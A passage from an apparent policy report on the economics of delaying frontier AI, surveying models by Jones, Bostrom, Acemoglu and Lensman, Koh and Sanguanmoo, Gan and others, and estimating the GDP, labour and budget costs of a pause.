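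China would remain outside such an arrangement. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks pacing seems feasible because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage would shrink if chip export controls failed, an objection Parrack also considers.

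If these estimates are right, Luria is too pessimistic about countries, because the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. But Larsen and Dean say that the year their cap would gain is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to start negotiations. A slowdown that long would cost far more than the single percentage point of growth that Amodei had in mind, so someone who supports a one-year delay might still oppose a ten-year one.

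## What economic models say about the right speed

A comparison based on Clancy's prices can show whether a given delay is worth its cost, but not how long the best delay would be. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. Since 2023, several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have built mathematical models that address one or both of these problems. Most of the models assume a planner who knows the odds and picks the speed that is best for people as a whole. A real government can't use them to work out how fast to go, because nobody has measured the most important inputs, such as the chance of catastrophe, but they can show which unknowns matter most.

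### Growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g each year, and each year brings a chance δ (delta) of extinction. When society switches the AI off, the growth and the danger both end, and the survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. The planner should let the AI run until

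v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

Suppose the AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year. Then g / δ is 10, and the AI should run until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma).

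If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a cumulative chance of extinction of about one in three. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount to wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when c is 1.57. The AI should therefore run for only four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should run for about two and a half years.

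If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, g / δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1. The threshold is a risk of about 1.7 per cent a year, a sixth of the growth rate. A small difference in the estimated risk can therefore change the result from 40 years of AI to none. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. If γ is 2 and the AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 4.9 per cent. A far more productive AI would hardly change this limit, which would rise only to 7.1 per cent even if the AI delivered infinite consumption at once.

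Longer lives make much more difference. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. So unless γ is close to 1, the best reason to accept a serious risk is the hope of medical progress, and the promise of enormous wealth adds little. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that when γ is above 1, a planner should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

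Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would prevent all those generations from living. If AI also lengthens lives, all those generations would live longer too, and in one of Jones's examples the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent.

AI does not become safer with time in this model, although Jones notes that it may be best to wait for as long as the risk can still fall. Houlden (2024) adds pauses to the model in an essay also called *The AI Dilemma*. An error in the original code hid some of the best pauses. In the corrected code from August 2025, pausing first is the best choice in some cases.

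### How long to wait while AI becomes safer

Bostrom once calculated that a delay of millions of years might be justified, counting everyone who might ever live. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive today and reaches a very different conclusion. It compares launching superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

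The simplest version offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

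(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk, but about one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. The best wait in years is

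t = (1 / r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the chance of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the present death rate (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year's work would lower it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and only about a fifth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway, so about 2 per cent of people would lose their chance at a much longer life. The gain and the loss are therefore about equal at 9.4 years, and waiting longer would lose more lives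 than it saved.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other starting points:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

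The longest waits are justified when safety work moves at a moderate pace, because a short wait is enough when it moves very fast, and waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile when it moves very slowly, unless the risk is very high.

The results also depend on how much people care about the far future. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, centuries of extra life count for less, and the 8-month wait in the table grows to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, that wait disappears.

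Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can study it directly. In one example, the system is five years away and a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk. The best plan is to finish building it, then pause for about 1.3 years before releasing it widely. In many of the cases Bostrom considers, it would be best to speed up development before the pause.

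This counts against early delays, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, if most useful safety research can't be done until a much more powerful system exists. Amodei believes today's models already make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, some of the fast progress Bostrom expects later can be made now, which makes an early delay more valuable.

No single launch date suits everyone. Old or sick people have less time to wait, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose, so both groups should prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people do. In Jones's model, too, poor people have more reason to accept the risk than rich people.

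The approach has angry critics. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong complained that the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would quote it to argue for going faster anyway. The reply was that counting only existing people may be part of a more plausible view, and that the paper doesn't present it as the whole truth.

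The results depend heavily on what a model counts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of advanced AI against other threats to humanity's survival instead of against old age. Binder was surprised to find that taking a risk of a few per cent, far below 97 per cent, could be rational.

### When a choice cannot be undone

Jones and Bostrom treat the risk as a known number. Waiting has another benefit if it gives people time to learn more about the risk.

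Suppose a technology has an 80 per cent chance of being worth $10 billion a year and a 20 per cent chance of costing $30 billion a year. Adopting it at once gains an average of $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over ten years. Suppose also that everyone will know after one year which outcome is true, even if nobody uses the technology. A society that waits, and then adopts it only if it is beneficial, gains an average of $8 billion in each of the nine remaining years, or $72 billion. Waiting is worth $52 billion more than adopting at once. This difference is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

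The example assumes that a society can't abandon the technology after adopting it. If people could drop a bad technology after the first year, they should adopt it immediately, because they would gain an average of $2 billion in the first year on top of the same $72 billion. Waiting has option value here because adoption is irreversible and because people learn more about the technology over time even without adopting it.

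*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

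A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so one sector after another adopts the technology, starting with those where it could do least damage. Adoption is slow at first and speeds up as people become more confident.

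In the paper's worked example, the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year. The chance that the new one leads to a disaster starts at 20 per cent. A disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average and cause damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. The formula implies that after 40 years about 78 per cent of sectors should be using the new technology in the slower-growth case, but only 30 per cent in the faster-growth case.

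In some economic models, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage it could do grows along with its abilities, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them. Both reasons depend on the assumption that after a disaster the technology would do more harm than good in every sector. If it would still do more good than harm in some sectors, faster growth can be a reason to adopt it sooner.

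In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong order, because they bear only part of the damage. AI disinformation, they point out, might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors while other sectors remain free to decide whether to adopt the technology. Because the model covers the use of a technology rather than its invention, it supports limits on particular uses of AI much more directly than it supports a halt to training.

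The weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model may be that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They admit that early use could teach people more or increase the risk. The economist Joshua Gans has studied the case in which people learn from adoption itself. Gan (2026) summarises the result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*: learning from adoption generally favours faster adoption, since a ban would also stop the learning.

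### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People probably learn in both ways. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine them in one model. Each period, a company chooses the scale of a technology, which it can increase but never reduce. It learns by using the technology more widely and also as time passes, because some side effects take years to appear. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or stand to gain too much if the technology succeeds.

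The regulator first works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself. It chooses a scale ℓ for each period t so as to maximise

the expected sum of βᵗ⁻¹ × V(μ, ℓ), where ℓ can never fall

V is society's gain in that period given the current belief μ that the technology is good, and β is slightly below 1 because later gains count for less. The resulting plan sets a cap for the company, which may always stay below it. The cap rises only while the news is good. For example, a regulator might let a company offer an AI agent to a million people this quarter and to ten million in the next if no serious accident has happened.

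The cap works because the company is biased towards going too fast. If it goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the regulator's own plan. If it goes slower despite its bias, it must have learned something worrying or expect to learn something important soon, and society benefits from its caution too. Either way, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology, whatever the company knows and however biased it is. No other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, although another might do better on average.

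Some other policies can provide the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that only the adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning that a regulator who wants the best for society never has a reason to abandon it later. The limit also works if waiting makes the technology safer as well as better understood.

The model doesn't determine how strict the cap should be. A regulator who is confident that a technology is good might set the cap so high that the company never reaches it. The result is about the form of the rule, and it fits Amodei's idea of pacing better than it fits a pause of fixed length.

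A slower pace may be best even if AI poses no risk of disaster. *Optimal Gradualism*, by Lehr and Restrepo, and separate work by Beraja and Zorzi study models in which slower automation eases job loss. People who lose their jobs need time to find or train for new ones, and those with few savings may have to cut their spending sharply in the meantime. This is a reason to slow automation, perhaps with a temporary tax. Halting frontier training would be a clumsy way to do this, because employers could keep automating jobs with the models they already have.

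### Promising both safety and a short delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government could promise both to limit monthly risk, as in the AI Futures Project's plan, and to delay AI development by no more than a year, so that China could not catch up. The answer depends on how productive safety research is.

In this model, the danger in any month is

(danger of running the current AI + danger of developing a stronger one) × e⁻ˢ

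where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads development over more months, which prolongs the danger of running each system. It reduces the total danger only if researchers learn enough in the extra time.

Gan's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. They describe a period of very rapid progress that takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of running the final system would be about 57 times the permitted level, so research would have to halve it almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. A year's delay would extend the 18 months to 30. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can reduce the danger to the permitted level within that time.

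Gan also describes a policy that would work if safety research were at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. The company would use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follow the development path it would otherwise have started at the beginning of that year. Because its computing power would have quadrupled during that year, development would need only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research could use the rest. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent.

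Because customers would get no service for two and a half years, they would lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, they would lose only 4.1 per cent under a milder version with seven and a half months of learning.

A company can also do more safety research without slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers taking the computing power for it from customers instead of from capability research. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent and delays no new capability, but customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period of rapid progress. Someone who thinks 51 per cent is still far too high would need a slowdown as well.

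### What the models leave out

Most of these models have one planner and no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition between three companies. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates. When they race, they pass through the period of rapid progress in 18 months. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 4 per cent. Gan assumed the 18 months, so the useful result is the size of the gap between the two times. The common rule does not account for what customers lose by waiting, so 69 months is not necessarily best for society.

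If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule for all three. Six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from going faster.

Rival countries are harder to include. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* represents China as a fixed deadline, and the models of Jones, Bostrom, and Acemoglu and Lensman have no foreign rival. These models can therefore make a slowdown in one country look better than it is.

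The models also have no share prices, debts or bankruptcies, so they leave out the cost of disrupted investment. Bostrom mentions recession as one way a pause could go wrong, but the formula for the best wait does not include it. A sudden halt could therefore cost more than these models imply, while a limit that companies expected years in advance might cost little extra.

Finally, the planner in these models wants what is best for everyone, which may not be true of a real regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator who knows less than the company, but not one who fears blame or favours established firms. Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes require detailed knowledge of the possible damage in every sector, which they admit would be hard to get. Bostrom warns of rules that create paperwork without reducing the danger, and of a short moratorium that turns into a permanent ban.

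Because of some omissions, the models overstate how much risk is worth taking. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to recover, so they would accept less risk than Jones does in his calculations.

| Model | Favours speed when | Favours a gradual pace or a wait when | Favours a stop when |
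|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | the risk is small compared with the growth AI brings, or AI greatly lengthens lives | not an option: the AI runs at full speed or not at all | the yearly risk exceeds about a sixth of the growth rate, or people are already rich enough |
| Bostrom | the risk is low, or waiting hardly reduces it | the risk is high and safety work steadily reduces it | catastrophe is almost certain and safety work makes no progress |
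| Acemoglu and Lensman | sectors can easily switch back | the damage could be large and lasting, and time brings information | a sector could do great damage and the risk is still high (a temporary ban) |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | the regulator is confident that the technology is good | evidence is still arriving and nobody can reduce the scale later | the evidence turns bad, so the cap stops rising |
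| Gan, on ceilings and deadlines | the risk is already below the ceiling | safety research is productive enough to meet the ceiling before the deadline | the company needs time to build up safety knowledge first (a temporary halt) |

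## How large are the gains that a delay would postpone?

Models of how fast AI should advance assume a growth rate. Economists disagree widely about the actual rate and about whether AI will raise output once or make it grow faster permanently. The cost of a delay depends on both.

### One-off gains, faster growth and a lasting drag

If AI raises output only once, a one-year delay costs about one year's worth of the full gain, whether that gain arrives all at once or builds up over a decade. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of a one-off gain. It raised productivity growth while it spread, and the effect on growth faded once the market was saturated.

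If AI permanently raises growth, the loss from a delay depends on the size of the increase. If growth rises from 2 per cent to 4 a year late, output stays 1.9 per cent lower than it would have been without the delay, since 1.02 / 1.04 is 0.981. If growth rises from 2 per cent to 15, the same delay keeps output about 11 per cent lower. Because the economy still grows by 2 per cent during the delay, it ends up about six months behind in the first case and about ten months behind in the second.

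If a rule holds growth at 3 per cent when it could have been 4, output falls further behind every year. After two years it is 1.9 per cent lower, the same as after the one-year delay, and after twenty years it is 18 per cent lower. Unlike a pause that ends on schedule, a restriction produces this widening gap only if it stays in force and keeps slowing progress.

### What a one-year delay would cost by 2030

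*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the size of the gains. It describes three scenarios for the United States in 2030, without assigning them probabilities. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Jones, one of its five authors, also wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the model, the economy consists of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. AI's direct effect on productivity is roughly the product of four numbers: the share of national income that goes to labour, the share of tasks that AI can affect, how often people actually use AI for those tasks, and the gain each time they do. In the middle scenario, which the paper calls substantial, this comes to

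0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 per cent. The last number is a logarithm, and it means that AI makes each task about 57 per cent more productive. In mid-2026, by the paper's estimates, AI could affect only 14 per cent of tasks, and people used it for about a tenth of those.

GDP rises by much more than 3 per cent in this scenario because firms also add machines and computing power to do the work they automate. It ends up 8.3 per cent higher than it would have been without AI. The extra capital wears out, however, and at the paper's depreciation rate of 5 per cent a year, replacing it would take about 2.4 per cent of GDP, or well over a quarter of the added output. AI chips probably lose their value faster than 5 per cent a year.

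According to Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, American GDP without AI would be $33.56 trillion at the start of 2030, in 2025 prices. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the totals for the three scenarios. Neither source estimates the cost of a delay, but it can be worked out from the growth rates in Brown's paper. In the substantial scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3 per cent higher than it would be without AI, after growing by 5.4 per cent over the previous year instead of 2 per cent. A year earlier, it must therefore have been about 4.7 per cent higher. If everything about AI ran a year late, the gain in 2030 would be about 4.7 per cent instead of 8.3 per cent.

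| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP with no delay | $34.10 trillion | $36.34 trillion | $44.44 trillion |
| GDP after a one-year delay | $33.96 trillion | $35.13 trillion | $38.86 trillion |
| Shortfall, per year | $0.14 trillion (0.4%) | $1.2 trillion (3.3%) | $5.6 trillion (12.5%) |
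| Shortfall if adoption continues during the delay | about $0.05 trillion | about $0.6 trillion | about $2.8 trillion |

The last row is closer to the effect of a halt in training. In this scenario, AI's abilities stay the same for a year while firms keep adopting existing AI, which cuts the cost by at least half. This rough estimate comes from putting a year-old level of ability into the paper's equations and allowing for the unemployment that the model predicts.

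The model ends in 2030. If the gains stopped growing then, a one-year delay would cost at most one year of the full gain: $0.5 trillion in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one. If growth continued at its 2030 pace, the economy would remain 3.3 or 12.5 per cent behind where it would have been without the delay for as long as that pace lasted.

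A six-week delay costs far less. If the whole industry had stopped for as long as Anthropic did in November 2026, and adoption had stopped too, output in the substantial scenario would be about 0.4 per cent lower at the start of 2030, or roughly $140 billion a year. A delay by one company costs even less, because its customers can switch to other providers.

Most Americans seem to expect something like the substantial scenario. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how much people would use it, then ran the answers through the model. The median answer implied GDP 8.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and the middle half of answers implied gains of between 3 and 19 per cent.

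According to Anthropic's summary, some of the economists who reviewed the model felt that the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others that the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because physical work such as running experiments still holds researchers back. If AI speeds up research much more than that, a delay would postpone larger gains than the table suggests.

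GDP also leaves out longer lives, which made up about 40 per cent of Clancy's estimate of the value of faster progress. But the scenarios exclude recessions, financial crises and catastrophes caused by AI, any of which could shrink the gains.

### Who would lose from a delay

In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is almost a third higher than it would have been without AI, yet workers as a whole earn almost exactly the same. Korinek and colleagues explain that labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent while the economy is 1.32 times as large as it would have been, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, which raises their income by 81 per cent. In the substantial scenario, they receive about nine-tenths of the gain.

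A delay would therefore cost shareholders a great deal by 2030 but cost workers as a group very little. Some workers, such as office staff, might gain from a delay, while others, such as electricians, might lose. The model separates people in cognitive occupations, such as managers, sales staff and office workers, from everyone else. Cognitive workers make up 62 per cent of the workforce. In the extreme scenario, they earn 31 per cent less in total than they would have without AI, partly because nearly 18 per cent of them are unemployed. Wages in other occupations, such as construction, are 34 per cent higher.

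These results depend on how quickly the economy can add capital. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 9 per cent lower than it would have been without AI if capital is much harder to add than Korinek and colleagues assume, and 30 per cent higher if capital is available without limit at the usual price. In standard models, capital catches up in the long run and wages rise by the full productivity gain. So workers eventually lose from a delay, but much of their loss comes after 2030.

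Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, extended the scenarios to ten years using the paper's own code. Over that period, workers as a whole would need compensation only in the modest scenario, where the economy grows too little to make up for labour's smaller share of income. In the other two, total labour income is at least as high as it would have been without AI.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that keeping cognitive workers' total income at its old level in the extreme scenario would cost about 9 per cent of GDP a year, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. They say there is no precedent for transfers of that size in response to technological change. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic. Governments can raise large sums quickly, as the United States did in 2020, when unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent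 of GDP during a slump. They could also shift taxes from wages to consumption. If labour receives 45 per cent of income, each dollar of tax shifted eventually leaves workers 55 cents better off, because owners of capital pay that amount.

Tabarrok also points out that much of the adjustment can happen without anyone losing a job. A retiring accountant needn't retrain as a nurse if a young person who might have become an accountant chooses nursing instead. This takes time, and Tabarrok admits that it achieves little by 2030. That is also a reason to prefer slower change, since more accountants will retire in ten years than in four.

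A government that could tax capital and share the proceeds would have less reason to delay AI for workers' sake, because the larger economy could then make everyone better off. If it can't or won't, the headline cost of delay overstates what most households would lose. Workers already start from a worse position than the model assumes. Brown reports that labour's share of American income fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

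### Whether growth could reach double digits

The largest estimates of the cost of delay depend on growth like that in the extreme scenario. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests that 30 per cent or more is possible. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving very fast, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they argue that growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

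They advise people to think about the size of the economy before its growth rate, because few who predict growth of 15 per cent a year have pictured how large the economy would become. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by only 4.7 per cent a year. At 16.6 per cent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory, because automation could stop the supply of workers from limiting growth. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold.

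Automation would have to be fast and spread across the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. But when AI makes something cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on whatever still needs human work or scarce materials. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI can produce in unlimited amounts, while output of everything else stays the same. If people switch between the two as reluctantly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the economy can at most double in size, which over 15 years is growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Moll and Imas list messy jobs and goods that depend on a human relationship among the things that could limit growth in this way.

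Thirdly, somebody must buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. The extreme scenario is vulnerable on this point because it combines a huge rise in production with flat labour income and leaves out further job losses from falling demand. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) objects more broadly that almost all studies of this kind estimate how much AI would increase what people can produce, and few examine what people would want AI for.

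The fourth assumption is that cyberattacks by AI do not destroy much of the value. If Amodei is right that AI agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, developing AI quickly would not deliver all the growth that a delay is supposed to postpone.

Finally, AI would have to automate research so thoroughly that technology improved explosively. Even the extreme scenario, in which research contributes little to growth, may depend on automated research, because it assumes that AI's abilities rise very quickly. Anthropic says this would probably require AI systems that improve themselves.

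Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that AI able to replace most human labour could make growth about ten times faster. In their account, a growing AI workforce would produce more ideas as well as more output, and a burst of automation would speed growth further. They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from GATE, a model of AI and the economy, in which growth may exceed 20 per cent once AI has automated only 30 per cent of useful tasks. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs the same share of tasks and growth is 15 per cent.

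Economists who use the same formula can reach very different estimates of the gains from AI. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimates differ only because they put different numbers into the formula. Acemoglu estimated a gain of about 0.7 per cent in total over a decade. Korinek and colleagues place Aghion and Bunel among forecasters who expected gains of roughly 1.5 per cent a year.

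More argument may not settle how large the gains from AI would be. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests they begin with different beliefs about how the world changes.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, use AI firms' investment to infer how large a boom those firms must expect, instead of counting tasks. That boom would raise GDP by between 5 and 58 percentage points by 2030, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Jessica Wachter said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* that the lowest figure, about five points in all, was already "baked in" even if AI stopped improving. If so, a halt would put at risk only the gains above those five points. But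 the method measures what companies believe, and the companies spending heavily on data centres could all be wrong.

A delay can be expensive even without double-digit growth. If AI raised growth to the 4 to 5 per cent that Moll and Imas find reasonable, a one-year delay would leave American output 1.9 to 2.9 per cent lower for as long as the faster growth lasted, or roughly $600 billion to $900 billion a year in an economy of about $31 trillion. The loss would be smaller if growth sped up gradually, which Moll and Imas think likely, or if firms could keep adopting existing models during the delay.

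### Delaying autonomous AI or giving it up

Some people would go further than a delay and permanently keep AI as a tool under human control. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates the economic cost of doing so by comparing two hypothetical economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people do their jobs but can never replace them. In Agent World, AI systems can do any work at least as well as people can, and can copy themselves.

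Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Tool World grew by an average of 2.0 per cent a year, barely more than the 1.8 per cent expected without AI. Agent World grew by 5.8 per cent, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with extremely fast growth raise that average. Agent World's median growth rate was 4.6 per cent, which would make its economy about 1.7 times as large as Tool World's.

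Agent World does better than Tool World largely because of how Sytsma defines them. The number of people limits growth in Tool World, but growth has no equivalent limit in Agent World, where AI and human workers are perfect substitutes. Sytsma notes that studies of current AI suggest people and AI complement each other instead, which would make Agent World grow more slowly. Sytsma also assumes that somebody has already made autonomous AI safe in Agent World. Any time that work takes is part of the time needed to reach Agent World.

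In the same model, having self-copying agents arrive one year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of a year's GDP in the median run, so each month of delay would cost about 5 per cent of annual GDP, or $1.4 trillion. Estimates for the full year range very widely, from 20 to 380 per cent of GDP. These figures discount future gains by 8 per cent a year.

Sytsma also estimates that the safety benefits of Tool World would need to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times annual GDP to justify giving up Agent World until 2045. The lower figure applies to the planner who dislikes risk most. If a delay cost 5 per cent of annual GDP a month, that planner would lose as much after 24 months as from giving up agents altogether. At the higher figure, this would take 56 months. The comparison is rough because the monthly cost comes from a typical run, while the range reflects a planner's judgement of all the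 runs.

Both thresholds look low for an economy that could be several times larger, mainly because future gains are discounted and counted only up to 2045. If the difference in growth continued after that, the safety benefits would need to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual GDP. A permanent ban on autonomous AI shows the widening gap most clearly, and its cost depends heavily on the time horizon. A one-year delay costs much less in the typical run but is still very expensive in the most optimistic runs.

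### Budgets that already count on AI

Governments have begun to rely on productivity gains from AI that haven't arrived yet. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts the US government's finances for Congress, included such a gain in its main forecast for the first time. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, warns against spending the money from these gains in advance.

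By the budget office's rule of thumb, an AI slowdown that permanently cut annual productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points would add about $300 billion to total borrowing over ten years, because slower growth reduces tax revenue. If the slowdown only delayed those 0.1 points by a year, output would be 0.1 per cent lower for most of the decade instead of falling further behind each year, and the extra borrowing would be closer to $60 billion.

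Delaying a much larger boom would cost the government more. If AI could add two percentage points to growth, a one-year delay would, by the same rule, add an estimated $1 trillion or more to borrowing over the decade. Most of that would be a missed windfall, because the budget forecast assumes only a small gain. The rule may overstate the loss if most of the gain goes to capital, since payroll taxes fall only on wages.

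The forecast could prove wrong even if nobody slows AI down. CSIS argues that the recent rise in measured productivity mostly reflects firms cutting staff they had kept during the pandemic. If that rise is temporary, borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecasts based on it imply, more than seven times the cost of permanently losing 0.1 percentage points of growth. CSIS adds that policymakers are counting on AI to offset the damage from trade barriers and immigration limits, so disappointing gains would make those policies more expensive than they now appear.

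## How much of the gain depends on new frontier models?

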